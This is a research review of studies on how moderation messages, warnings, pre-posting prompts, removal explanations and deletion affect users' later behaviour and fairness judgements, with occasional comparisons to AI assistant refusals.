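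Changing what people post later is harder than getting them to delete one tweet. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6% of what the control group posted. The empathic replies lowered that share by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations and the disapproving reply by 0.11, but neither result was significant. The estimate for empathy is close to the 0.1 found in the 2021 trial, so the two trials conflict less than their significance tests suggest. But the second trial casts doubt on whether empathy caused the reduction, because the estimated effect of plain disapproval was at least as large.

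Recipients replied 418 times. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into 13 apologies, 180 that repeated the insult or attacked the sender, and 225 neutral ones. No wording drew noticeably more attacks than another. The pushback that reactance theory predicts was therefore common in the replies, but it did not appear in what recipients posted over the following month.

These replies were also public. Xenophobic tweets that got an empathic reply received about 0.9 likes on average, against 2.0 in the control group, partly because deleted tweets stop getting likes. Gennaro and colleagues think that losing this approval may be one reason people hold back. Normally only the user sees an assistant's refusal, so it couldn't work this way.

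### Messages that arrive before posting

In its own trial, Twitter stepped in a moment earlier, when someone pressed "Reply" on a message that software scored as offensive. It showed them the draft and asked whether they would like to review it, with buttons to send, edit or delete it. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, who all worked at Twitter at the time, tested this on 219,052 English-language users over six weeks in early 2021 (*Reconsidering Tweets*, 2022). Half of the users got the prompt whenever they wrote such a reply, up to twice a day, and the other half never saw it. The trial used only one wording, so it shows the effect of a neutral question but not whether another wording would work better.

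People with the prompt sent 5.8 offensive replies each over the six weeks, compared with 6.2 in the control group, a drop of 6.4%. They sent just as many replies in total. When prompted, people sent the draft unchanged 69% of the time, dropped it 9% of the time and chose to edit it 22% of the time. In a sample of 100 edits, 37 made the draft less offensive, 18 only disguised a swear word with asterisks or the like, 23 changed nothing that mattered, and three made it worse.

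Around three-quarters of the reduction in offensive replies came from people abandoning or cleaning up drafts when prompted, and the rest came from people writing fewer offensive drafts later. Prompted users wrote about 1.94 qualifying drafts each, compared with 2.06 for unprompted users, which accounts for roughly 0.12 fewer offensive replies per person. Abandoned and cleaned-up drafts account for roughly another 0.31, bringing the total to about the 0.4 that the trial found. The later effect may overstate how much people learned, because the software that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive replies, and someone who learns to write "f***" may score lower without being less offensive.

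People were most likely to edit or abandon a reply the first time they saw the prompt, and each further prompt made them more likely to send the draft unchanged. Habitual offenders showed the same pattern, and they took the first prompt about as seriously as everyone else did. Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing the prompt's text and design from time to time. The finding matters for assistants because they tend to repeat the same few refusal sentences.

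Reddit's Post Guidance is stricter. Volunteer moderators write rules, and the software checks a draft against them as the person types. Depending on the rule, it shows a message or blocks the post until the author fixes it. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2025) studied 97,616 people who began a post in one of 33 communities in summer 2023. They switched the feature on for a random half and followed each person for 28 days.

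The moderators' messages were blunt, such as "Your post title must be in form of a question", "You cannot include a URL in the title" and "Asking for tech support in posts is prohibited." People who had the feature submitted 13% fewer posts but had 5.8% more posts survive moderation (95% interval 0.6 to 11.2%). In raw numbers, the control group submitted 53,500 posts and 23,268 survived, while the group with the feature submitted 46,522 and 24,527 survived. The surviving posts also seem to have been better, as people with the feature received 29% more comments and 36% more upvotes.

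Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had expected people to participate more in the community as a result, but they didn't. The number of days people visited fell by 1.4%, which could be due to chance. This average may hide two opposite effects. Among people who submitted a post, those with the feature were active on 14% more days, so others with the feature may have given up and left. But that comparison is no longer randomized, because the feature influenced who submitted a post.

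Among people who submitted something, moderators removed 18% more submissions from those who had the feature. The researchers suspect that some users read the message, worked out which word had triggered the rule and spelled it differently to get past the rule. A refusal that names its reason could similarly help someone get around it.

### Why timing may matter

Twitter's prompt and a suspension warning both tell someone that their language is a problem, but the prompt appears before they post. At that stage the author has lost nothing, and Twitter's prompt hardly threatened their freedom, since it included a button for sending the reply unchanged. An author can also fix a draft in a few seconds without anyone knowing, whereas after publication they have to back down in public.

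A pause before posting may also help people who write something in anger and regret it later. Katsaros and colleagues designed the prompt for people in this "hot state", for whom a penalty the next day comes too late. The evidence for this benefit is mixed. If the prompt prevented regret, people who received it should have deleted fewer of their own tweets afterwards, but they deleted just as many as the control group. There is better evidence that stopping insults from being posted prevents offensive replies. Replies to the prompted users' tweets were offensive 2.9% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the control group.

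A message that stops people from posting is hard to miss, so it may discourage some whom a quiet removal would not. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that people often don't notice when a moderator removes their post, and carry on as though it had succeeded.

None of these trials randomised the timing, so the conclusions about timing rest on comparing different messages sent to different people. Yildirim and colleagues list timing as a question for future research. A refusal is closer to the early messages, since the user has published nothing and loses nothing. But the user can't choose to go ahead anyway, which makes a refusal more like Post Guidance's blocking rules than Twitter's question.

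### Chatbots that talk it over

A conversation might do more than a single sentence. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited 7,393 Reddit users to chat with a bot. Each had posted a comment that software rated toxic and that moderators or their automated tools removed. The 893 who agreed were randomly assigned to a control group, which heard nothing more, or to one of several conversations with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The trial ran in seven communities between August 2023 and April 2024, and participants received no payment.

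In the first wave, the bot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" It then explained the problem, told stories about the harm such comments do, or appealed to the community's norms, depending on the group. Many people got defensive and found the bot condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" For the second wave, the researchers told the bot to be casual and friendly and not to bring up the removed comment. It opened by asking either what makes online conversations productive or whether the person had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of.

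The share of conversations containing hostility fell from 29% in the first wave to 11% in the second, and the share in which people reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. But people were not randomly assigned to the waves, and the invitation changed along with the bot. About 20% of people accepted the first, more confrontational invitation and only 9% accepted the second, so the second wave may have attracted people who were readier to talk.

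In both waves, the people who had chatted did not differ significantly from the control group over four weeks in how toxic their comments were, whether moderators removed another of their comments, or how much they posted. In the second wave, Reddit also suspended the two groups about equally often.

Foote and colleagues consider several explanations. People may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or they may have meant it but failed to follow through, since many already knew that their comments were out of line. The measures could have missed an improvement because they tracked bad behaviour and not kindness. The bot may also have helped some people and provoked others, but the researchers doubt this because the quality of a conversation didn't predict later change. The explanation they find compelling is that the people who had good conversations rarely offended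 in the first place, so they had little room to improve. People with a more toxic history did have more hostile conversations, which supports this explanation.

That can't fully explain the result. By the study's estimates, about 60 to 70% of the control group had another comment removed within the month, so the participants as a whole had a lot of room to improve. A simpler possibility is that the trial was too small to detect an effect the size of those in the Twitter trials. Its results are compatible with the chatbot having cut the chance of another removal by as much as 13 percentage points in the first wave or 8 in the second, but also with it having raised the chance by as much as 8 points in either wave.

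### Emails and reminders still without full results

The Swiss newspaper Blick and the university ETH Zürich ran a trial with people whose comments Blick had declined to publish on its website for being toxic. These commenters normally hear nothing. In the trial, some got an email that just said the comment broke the guidelines, some got one asking them to think of the people it insulted, and some got one pointing out how few other comments are toxic. *Tackling harmful online comments with targeted email feedback* (Bronner, 2024), a conference presentation, reports in its summary that "initial results" suggest feedback improves people's later comments. The summary gives no figures and doesn't rank the three emails. Full results would be useful here, because someone whose comment never appears is in much the same position as someone whose request an assistant has refused.

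The other trial compares private with public reminders. *Timely Feedback and Toxic Communication* (Au-Yeung and Liu, 2025) is a registered plan to use software to detect toxic messages on a platform where people collaborate on code. Each sender would be randomly assigned to get a private note that the message may seem rude or disrespectful, a similar note visible to everyone in the thread, or no note. The researchers planned to include up to 500 people in each group, follow them for six weeks, and ask users whether they would pay more or less for a version of the platform with the reminders built in. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists no results, and no paper reporting them appears to have come out.

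### Where the trials agree and conflict on tone

Stressing the penalty has not helped in any trial that tested it. The tweets about what users lose when they are suspended were the least effective of the six, and warnings of consequences had no consistent effect in the 2021 trial. But all of those messages came from strangers. Violations fell on Facebook, where the company itself sent the warning along with the deletion. No trial has compared stern and gentle warnings from someone who can carry out the threat.

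A warning that works for only a few days would explain why the two Twitter trials' results seem to conflict on whether warning people has any effect. Yildirim and colleagues found an effect in the first week and none later, while the 2021 trial measured xenophobic tweets over four weeks.

The studies conflict more sharply over whether a softer tone reduces hostility. It seemed to in the chatbot trial, but it made no visible difference in the replies that Gennaro and colleagues collected. The likely reason is that the first chatbot confronted people with their own words and asked them to account for them, while all four Twitter replies were mild to begin with. If so, avoiding an accusing tone matters more than choosing between mild ones. Post Guidance complicates this, because its messages are full of "must" and "cannot", forceful language that tends to provoke reactance in experiments, yet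 people didn't measurably stay away. Many of those messages also told people exactly how to get their post through, which may have made up for the tone, but nobody has tested them against a politer set.

Most of these trials were too small to settle questions about wording. Two decently worded messages probably differ much less in effect from each other than either does from no message, and detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Only the Twitter prompt and Post Guidance trials had samples large enough to detect small differences, and neither randomised its wording.

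Most of the evidence suggests that warnings don't make people use a service less. The Twitter prompt didn't reduce the number of replies people sent, and neither Post Guidance nor the chatbots clearly reduced activity. People in the 2021 trial did tweet less overall, but Gennaro and colleagues found little sign of that when they looked for it again. None of the trials with results included questions about whether people trusted the platform or thought the message fair. Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the prompt affected people's experience of Twitter, and that someone answering an insult might have seen it as an unjustified obstacle to defending themselves.

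## What a reason adds when a post is removed

The best evidence on whether people think moderators treat them fairly is a survey that reached Reddit users within hours of a deletion. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues sampled posts less than 12 hours old, waited three hours, checked which ones moderators had deleted, and wrote to the people who had posted them. They collected 907 usable answers in a week.

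Only 24% of the people whose posts were deleted agreed that the deletion was fair, and 60% disagreed. Still, 43% thought it likely that they would post in the same community again, while 34% thought it unlikely. When they described the deletion in their own words, 37% mentioned not knowing why it had happened, 29% expressed frustration and 18% accepted it as appropriate. Some reported both confusion and frustration, including one who was "confused and angry" after spending half an hour on a post that seemed to break no rule.

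Forty-two percent of users hadn't noticed that their posts had been removed until the researchers wrote to them. Reddit doesn't automatically tell users about a removal, and they can still see the post on their own profile page.

The next table shows which circumstances were associated with judging the deletion fair and with expecting to post again. The figures are standardised coefficients, where 0 means no relation and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises. They come from separate regressions, so small differences between rows mean little.

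| Circumstance | Judged it fair | Expected to post again |
|---|---|---|
| Received an explanation | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Had expected the deletion | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Had noticed the deletion before the survey | 0.27 | No clear relation |
| Learned something new from the explanation | 0.20 | No clear relation |
| Found the community's rules clear | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Had noticed that the community had rules | 0.07 | No clear relation |
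| Spent longer on the post | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Had read the rules before posting | −0.31 | No clear relation |

The 40% who got an explanation rated the deletion about one point fairer on a five-point scale, other things being equal, but their expectation of posting again was only about a quarter of a point higher. Even the fairness gap may be due less to the reason than it seems. Up to 70% of the people without an explanation hadn't noticed the deletion, and the regression didn't adjust for that. Much of the gap could come from whether people heard about the deletion from a moderator or learned of it from the survey.

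Comparisons among the 360 people who got an explanation avoid most of this problem. Those who learned something new from the explanation thought the deletion was fairer. It made no detectable difference to perceived fairness whether people believed a bot or a human had sent the explanation, or whether it came as a public comment or a private message.

The paper's abstract says that people who read the guidelines were more likely to judge the deletion fair, but its regression shows they were less likely to, which the researchers call surprising. They point out that some rules are vague or hard to follow, and that some people lost posts despite trying to comply. Reactance theory suggests a similar explanation. People who have checked the rules and concluded that a post is allowed have good reason to believe they are free to publish it, so a deletion would threaten that belief more than it would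 for people who expected one.

Only 8.2% of the people the researchers contacted submitted the survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Most respondents were young men. The question about posting again measured people's intentions within hours of the deletion, when their feelings were fresh.

### Fair treatment and later rule-breaking

Procedural justice research suggests that perceived fairness matters even if nobody changes their mind about the deletion. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people follow rules more readily when they regard the authority behind them as legitimate. They judge legitimacy largely by whether the authority hears their side, applies the rules evenly and treats them with respect. A driver may resent a speeding fine and still think the officer behaved properly. Similarly, an explanation could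 help with an author who still disagrees with the removal, because it shows that the moderator was applying a rule and hadn't just disliked the post.

Tyler developed the theory for the offline world. Venkatesh, Tyler and colleagues argue in *In a New Light* that such ideas should extend to platforms because many problems there resemble long-standing ones in governing real-world communities.

With Facebook's permission, Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues (2021), in *Social media governance*, studied whether the procedural justice of its enforcement system affected how often people whose posts had been deleted broke the rules again. According to Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, one finding was that people educated about the rules in the week after a deletion were less likely to break them again.

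This supports teaching people the rules, which isn't quite the same as telling them why a particular post was removed. A general lesson may help someone who didn't know the rules, but it does little for someone who had read them and thought the post complied. In the Reddit survey, those were the people who felt most unfairly treated.

### Explanations and later deletions

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to examine how explanations for removals related to users' later posts and removals. Many of the explanations described the community's norms, so users could in principle learn from them. Explanations were associated with lower odds of later removals, and those from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

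People who received explanations also posted less afterwards, so part of the improvement may only reflect fewer chances to break a rule. The drop in posting also seems to conflict with the survey, where people who had an explanation were slightly more inclined to post again. Stated intentions often differ from behaviour, but a simpler possibility is that people posted less because they found out about the deletion, whatever the message said. If 42% of authors never notice a deletion, many of those who get no explanation will keep posting as before.

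*Balancing Acts* found that users broke fewer rules and received more upvotes after a post was deleted. These improvements were stronger when users received an explanation or guidelines, according to the University of Florida's summary, *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026). The study covers about 10,000 users and 99,000 posts in 40 Reddit communities. Like the study of bans on Zhihu, it compares the change in affected users' posts with the change in other users' posts over the same period.

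In their study, Shan and Qiu also found larger improvements after repeated deletions. This is the opposite of the "reactive spiral," in which each deletion makes people more defiant. But only people who keep posting can have several posts deleted, so the comparison may leave out those who left in anger after the first deletion.

The rise in upvotes is less certain than the fall in violations. A deleted post is often worse than its author's usual work, so the next one is likely to do better anyway. Comparing its author with people who had no such lapse doesn't remove this problem. Srinivasan and colleagues had the same problem on ChangeMyView, where only the fall in rule-breaking remained under a stricter comparison.

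### People who see someone else's explanation

Reddit moderators often explain a removal publicly, in a comment at the top of the deleted post's discussion, so dozens of readers might learn from it as well as the post's author. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha looked for this effect on readers in r/AskReddit and r/science, two communities with tens of millions of members each.

They identified people who had commented in a discussion where a moderator explained a deletion in June 2022, leaving out the author of the deleted post. They matched these bystanders with members who had not commented in any such discussion but had similar posting frequency, deletions, votes and vocabulary. Then they compared how the two groups changed over the next six months. There were nearly 5,000 bystanders in each community and well over 100,000 members to compare them with.

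The bystanders became more active than the comparison group, by about 0.45 posts a day in r/AskReddit and 0.03 in r/science. Comments also grew as a share of what they posted, by around 20 percentage points in both communities. Moderators deleted their posts as often as before. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha suggest that a public explanation shows people that someone is looking after the community, which makes them more willing to take part.

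A shift of 20 percentage points is hard to believe as the effect of one moderator's note. The comparison group may have produced it. Bystanders had to have commented in June, but members of the comparison group only had to have posted during the preceding months. Someone who lost interest in r/science in March could still be in that group, and would post less after June. The researchers also couldn't see who had read an explanation, and some bystanders probably commented before it appeared and never came back.

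The unchanged deletion rate seems to conflict with Shan and Qiu's finding that people learn from seeing others' posts deleted. However, the people in their study had also lost a post of their own. Perhaps people learn from others' deletions only when they already have a reason to pay attention.

Public explanations may embarrass the person whose post was removed. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, one moderator says they avoid public notices because people hate public shaming even more than being moderated. In the Reddit survey, people who got a public comment thought the removal was about as fair as people who got a private message did, which doesn't support this worry. The result might be different on a forum where everyone knows each other.

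### What 11.8 million messages show about wording

Zhou and colleagues studied whether it matters how long an explanation is and how warm or stern it sounds. Everyone in their data got a message about a deletion, so the study can compare kinds of message but can't show whether a message is better than none.

The scores for withdrawal, resistance and compliance are less intuitive than their names. Someone whose posting doesn't change scores 0.065 for withdrawal, and the score reaches 0.5 only when posting falls to about a sixth of its earlier level. The average of 0.081 after removals for formatting mistakes is therefore close to no withdrawal. The resistance score reaches 0.5 only when the user's later moderation rate is 50%. At a rate of 20%, it is below 0.01, so a user who regularly breaks the rules can still score as compliant.

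#### Bots and human moderators

Users complied most after messages from bots. Average compliance was 0.078 higher than after messages from accounts shared by a team of moderators, and 0.045 higher than after messages from individual moderators. The gap between bots and humans was small for formatting mistakes and larger for harmful or illegal content. Zhou and colleagues call this an "impersonality advantage".

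The study's counts support the simpler explanation that bots get the easiest cases. Bots sent 86% of the messages, and more than half of those were about accounts that were too new, unverified or short of karma, the points Reddit users earn from other people's votes. Such account problems made up 15% of individual moderators' messages. A user whose account is too new can meet the age requirement by waiting, without changing their behaviour. Harmful or illegal content accounted for 0.5% of the bots' messages, 4% of the individual moderators' and 7% of the shared accounts'.

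Even within one type of violation, a bot can act only on what its rules detect, which probably leaves the arguable cases to humans. The researchers also identified bots by their usernames, so they would have counted a bot with an unusual name as a human.

The two 2019 studies found no difference between bots and humans in perceived fairness or later deletions. Neither these studies nor Zhou and colleagues' results support the idea that an explanation works better when a person sends it. It is still unclear whether a bot's explanation works better.

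#### Which wording went with defiance

To measure style, Zhou and colleagues used software to count words in categories such as pronouns, negations and positive emotion, then combined the counts into 32 dimensions. The names of the dimensions are the researchers' interpretations. A message scores high on "warm social tone" because it contains many social and positive words, whether or not a reader would call it warm.

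Across all types of violation, users resisted more after long messages and after messages that combined numbers with references to the community (an invented example is "All 40,000 of our members follow this rule"). They resisted less after messages with a warm tone, positive descriptions or an explanation of causes. Addressing the user directly and positively was associated with less withdrawal but more resistance.

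In one of the paper's stronger results, messages in a conversational style, with many pronouns and few marks of analytical writing, were associated with more resistance than analytical messages. This conflicts with the paper's summary that formal, authoritative or elaborate language increases resistance.

The researchers then asked whether the best wording depends on what the user did wrong. The table shows some of the clearest differences. A positive figure means that more of the feature went with more resistance, and a negative figure means that more of the feature went with less resistance.

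| Feature of the message | Account problems | Harmful or illegal content |
|---|---|---|
| Length and elaboration | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Numbers and references to the community | 0.34 | 1.14 |
| Direct, positive address | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Emphatic appeals to help others | −0.32 | −1.05 |

More reasoned argument in a removal explanation, as measured by connecting words, was associated with more resistance over account problems and less over formatting mistakes. Zhou and colleagues infer that reasons help when the user can correct the fault. This makes sense, because a user can fix a title in seconds but can't change an account's age. It also fits the Post Guidance trial, where specific instructions before posting helped more posts avoid removal.

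For harmful content, emphatic, negative messages about what the user had done were associated with more withdrawal but not with better behaviour, and few message features were associated with better outcomes of any kind. The researchers conclude that wording can stop such users from posting but can't easily improve their behaviour. For serious violations, they recommend short messages that appeal to the good of the community. They recommend saving detailed reasoning for procedural mistakes.

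That advice rests on very few results. The researchers tested whether each of the 32 dimensions worked differently for five types of violation than for account problems, on three outcomes, which makes 480 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 24 would look significant by chance alone. After a correction designed to keep false positives to about 5% of the findings, 33 tests were still significant. The other 447 gave no reliable sign that the right wording depends on the violation.

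Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that wording works similarly across categories, with a few exceptions. The smaller categories could also have been too noisy to show differences. Only about 1% of the messages concerned harmful or illegal content, a category that includes copyright infringement as well as malicious posts. Advice about "serious" violations may therefore rest partly on copyright cases, such as posting someone else's photograph.

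Even the 33 results that survive the correction for multiple tests are associations. Moderators may write longer messages to especially stubborn users, in which case the stubbornness explains both the length and the resistance. Moderators also reuse standard texts, so comparing wordings partly means comparing the communities that wrote them. The correction protects against chance findings but doesn't address either problem. Zhou and colleagues say that their data can't establish causes.

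### Who gets a reason in the first place

Moderators choose when to explain a deletion, which also complicates every comparison between explained and unexplained deletions. In a MetaFilter forum thread about the Reddit records study, also titled *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), several moderators described how they choose. One had learned to say, "Reasons are for reasonable people". Another, who ran two large Reddit communities, had become much more selective "in the interests of time and sanity". A third had almost entirely stopped giving reasons because some people would fight over any rule.

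If moderators often explain removals only when they expect a good response, the people who receive explanations are the ones who would have behaved better anyway. Another participant in the thread raised this objection, asking whether explanations change people or whether moderators learn who will respond well and explain only to them. The moderators are few and pseudonymous, so their comments show that this selection happens but not how often.

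The results for bots count somewhat against this objection. A bot sends its message to everyone who triggers a rule, whether or not they are likely to improve. If human moderators' explanations worked because the moderators chose recipients who were likely to improve, those recipients should have done better afterwards than people who got a bot's explanation. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found no significant difference. However, bots mostly deal with mechanical mistakes that are easy to avoid, which could have raised their results to match those of human moderators.

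Communities also differ in whether their moderators explain removals. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha planned to include r/politics and r/technology in their bystander study but dropped both because the moderators there gave no explanations. Unless researchers compare people within a single community, part of the apparent effect of a reason may come from differences between communities such as r/science and r/politics.

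## How people judge deletion, flags and replies in survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign who sees an explanation instead of leaving that decision to a moderator. They can also compare different responses to the same invented post, which is difficult on a live platform. However, participants nearly always judge responses to someone else's post.

### Insults, false claims and offensive communities

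In the widest comparison, *Tackling (misleading) incivility online* (Wiesner, 2026), 572 internet users in Austria judged scenarios in which a human or AI moderator responded to an insult or to misinformation, with or without an explanation. The moderator deleted the comment, flagged it, posted a reminder of the guidelines, or used counterspeech, which is a reply that objects to what the comment said.

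People generally favoured deleting insults, but for misinformation they preferred responses that engage with the commenter, such as counterspeech. This makes sense, since a reply can correct a false claim but can't undo an insult. People also accepted moderation by humans more readily than moderation by AI, and their political identity and views on censorship influenced their answers. The main findings don't cover whether the moderator gave an explanation.

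Wiesner measured acceptance, or whether people approved of the moderation. In a summary for the University of Vienna, Barr wrote that people "trusted" human moderators more, but people can approve of a decision without trusting whoever made it.

An American study of misleading news also found little support for deletion. In *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2022) had paid raters look up evidence about 368 articles and say what platforms should do with each. Each article had 54 raters, a third of them liberal and a third conservative. They wanted a flag in 34% of ratings, hiding (showing the article to fewer people) in 27%, and deletion in 12%. A majority wanted a flag for 104 articles, hiding for 70 and deletion for 12. Whenever a majority wanted an article hidden, a majority also wanted it flagged, so the raters seem to have considered flagging milder than hiding, and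 deletion the most severe step.

Raters often disagreed about particular articles. For 146 articles, between 30 and 70% of raters wanted a flag. A platform that always followed the majority on flags would still have gone against about 24% of raters on the average article.

Jhaver (2024), in *Bans vs. Warning Labels*, asked 1,023 American adults about whole communities that often host offensive material. They chose between banning the community, showing visitors a flag before they enter, and doing neither. Everyone answered the same questions, so this was a survey and not an experiment.

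| What the community often contains | Prefer a ban | Prefer a flag | Prefer neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 45.1% | 44.1% | 10.8% |
| Violent content | 39.8% | 51.1% | 9.1% |
| Sexually explicit content | 28.8% | 61.8% | 9.4% |

People who cared more about free speech were more in favour of flags but not significantly less in favour of bans. The best predictor of support for a ban was the belief that the community has a bad influence on other people. In the written answers, many people said that users should be free to choose what they see, and some found a community-wide ban too crude. This second group might be more willing to see a single post deleted, because that would not penalise members who have done nothing wrong.

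Across these studies, people's preferences depend heavily on the content. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed 2,622 Germans and Americans eight invented exchanges each and found that the type and severity of the message affected people's judgements more than its context did. According to the University of Mannheim's summary, people rejected overt hate speech much more strongly than subtler forms such as discriminatory language.

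### What deletion adds to a reprimand

In *Breaking the Silence*, Sasse and Grossklags (2023) measured separately whether people approved of a response and whether they felt better off because of it. They asked 839 German speakers to imagine joining a Facebook group for residents of their city. In one post, a student was looking for a room, and a man had replied with a suggestive chat-up line. In another, a mother was looking for a nanny, and a man had called her uncaring and asked why she didn't stay at home herself.

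Some participants saw these comments, while others saw only a notice that the moderation team had deleted them. The moderator also either said nothing, noted that they had contacted the author privately, or publicly told the author that the comment was degrading and against the rules, which made six versions in total.

Leaving the comments up and saying nothing had the worst results. Compared with that, a public reprimand raised feelings of safety by 0.83 standard deviations and a private message by 0.53. Deleting the comments also made people feel safer and more inclined to take part, and adding a reprimand to deletion had no further effect on either.

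The table shows how ratings changed when the moderator sent the same message but also deleted the comments. The figures are in standard deviations, and a positive figure means deletion raised the rating.

| What participants rated | With a public reprimand | With a private message |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe in the group | +0.26 | – |
| Intending to take part | +0.22 (could be chance) | +0.34 |
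| Effectiveness against further offences | +0.74 | +1.01 |
| Trust in the moderation, women | No clear difference | +0.43 |
| Trust in the moderation, men | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Fairness, women | −0.76 | −0.61 |
| Fairness, men | −0.93 | −0.80 |

The most effective response can differ from the one that seems fairest. Adding deletion to a public reprimand made people feel slightly safer but made the moderators seem considerably less fair. Trust didn't fall along with fairness, which is surprising because participants who rated the moderators as fairer also tended to trust them more, with a correlation of 0.80. A platform that used fairness ratings to estimate trust would have wrongly concluded that deletion reduced it.

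Sasse and Grossklags suggest that people want to see an offence before they judge the punishment. Participants in the deletion groups never saw the comments, so they had to trust the moderator. The researchers propose testing whether a button that reveals a deleted comment would make deletion seem fairer. Their definition of fairness may also have contributed to the gap, because it included transparency, which hiding a comment almost inevitably reduces.

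The study found no overall effect of deletion on fairness ratings, but deletion lowered them when the moderator had also reprimanded the author. Silent deletion must have seemed fairer, then, than leaving the comments up and doing nothing. The fairness findings are more tentative than those on safety and taking part, which the researchers had predicted. The paper repeats the women's test statistics for the men's fairness ratings, which looks like a copying error.

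Part of the effect on safety seems to come from what people infer about the group. On a scale from 0 to 5, participants rated how common sexism was in the group at 3.37 when the comments were visible and 2.06 when moderators had deleted them. Adding a public reprimand to a deletion notice partly undid this reduction, probably because people could tell from the reprimand what the comment had been like.

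In *Normative change and culture of hate*, Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018) compared how deletion and critical replies affected the amount of hate speech people later posted in an experimental online forum. According to Sasse and Grossklags's summary, moderate deletion reduced hate speech, but there was no sign that critical replies did. A public reprimand might therefore do a lot to reassure bystanders but little to prevent further insults.

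### Who deletes, and how fully they explain

In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) tested removal explanations in an experiment with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Participants read a post that was either profane or hateful towards immigrants, then saw a blurred copy with a notice saying that a human moderator or an algorithm called ModerHate had removed it. One version of the notice said only that the post broke the guidelines, another added a link to them, and a third gave the specific reason.

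The content of the deleted post had the largest effect on how fair people thought the deletion was. On a seven-point scale, they rated deleting the hateful post as fairer than deleting the profane one by 1.24 points in the United States, 1.13 in the Netherlands and 0.80 in Portugal.

The specific reason made the process seem more transparent, but it didn't make the decision or the procedure seem significantly fairer. For a profane post, it changed trust only slightly, by an estimated −0.08 points on a seven-point scale when it came from the algorithm and +0.16 when it came from a human. The experiment therefore gives little support to Zhou and colleagues, who cite this research as showing that transparent explanations improve trust.

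When the algorithm removed a profane post, adding a link to the guidelines lowered the perceived fairness of the outcome by 0.28 points and trust by 0.26. The estimated effects were close to zero when a human sent the link. An AI assistant that says only that a request goes against its guidelines may have a similar effect, because it refers to the guidelines without saying which rule applies.

Explanations probably didn't raise fairness ratings in this experiment because a reason adds little when the reader can already guess it. Everyone had just read an obviously offensive post, and even the barest notice told them that it broke the rules. In the survey of Reddit authors, explanations did go with higher fairness ratings, but many of those authors didn't know what they had done wrong.

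The study also conflicts with Wiesner's on whether people prefer human moderators. Gonçalves and colleagues found no difference between human and algorithmic moderators in perceived fairness, legitimacy or trust. When the notice gave the least detail, people rated the algorithm as more transparent than the human (4.90 points against 4.66), but this difference disappeared when the notice gave a specific reason. Masullo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021), in *How the Public Views Deletion of Offensive Comments*, a plainer account of the same experiment, report that people in Portugal found human moderators fairer, though the paper's main model has no such exception.

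The results probably conflict partly because each participant in the three-country experiment saw a single, plainly correct decision. The Austrian participants judged scenarios that varied several things at once, which may have drawn more attention to who the moderator was. The algorithm might also have done worse if it had deleted something harmless, since people tend to hold mistakes against algorithms more than against humans.

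### Ranking deletion, flags, warnings and delay

No experiment appears to have directly compared deletion, flags, warnings and delayed removal while measuring trust, reactance or the intention to return. Wiesner's comes closest, but it measured acceptance and didn't vary when the deletion happened. Sasse and Grossklags measured trust and the intention to take part, but tested neither flags nor delayed removal. Zhang, writing in *The Journal of Social Media in Society*, considered reactance, but the experiment compared neutral flags with flags calling a post false, and its participants were readers. Any ranking of the four has to combine studies that used different posts and asked different questions.

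Deletion seems to be the harshest of the responses that Atreja and colleagues compared, and flags the mildest. In Sasse and Grossklags' experiment, people rated it fairest to leave the comment up and publicly object to it. A flag also leaves the post up with a visible judgement, so people might rate it nearly as fair, but a short label is less personal than a named moderator explaining what was wrong.

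Warnings are harder to compare with the other responses, because bystanders usually can't see them. The closest equivalent is the note that a moderator had contacted the commenter privately. When the comments stayed up, this note made people feel somewhat less safe than a public reprimand did, and women also thought it was less fair. The commenter may well prefer a private message, but participants weren't asked to consider the commenter's point of view.

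There is almost no evidence on delayed removal. The experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues simulated returning to a discussion and finding a post gone, but all participants saw the post first, so the experiment can't show what difference the delay made. Bystanders might find a late deletion fairer because they had a chance to read the post, or they might resent that it stayed up so long.

The closest measure of return use in these experiments is whether people intended to take part in the group. That intention was about as strong when a public reprimand came with deletion as when it came without.

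The order may also change with the platform and the offence. In *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, Cai and Naderi (2024) report an experiment with 200 American users of Reddit and Twitter. Participants thought punishing illegal behaviour was fairer when a company moderated the platform than when users did. They thought approaches that aim to repair the harm were fairer for behaviour that broke the rules but not the law than for illegal behaviour.

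### Judging somebody else's post

Nearly all of these participants were bystanders, who had lost nothing and could see the matter from the victim's side. Gonçalves and colleagues warn against assuming that people whose own posts moderators remove would answer the same way. One reason they might not is the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself. In Jhaver's survey, people rated the bad influence of hateful communities at 5.00 out of 7 on others and 4.26 on themselves. Someone who worries about other readers has a reason to favour deletion that the post's author probably doesn't share.

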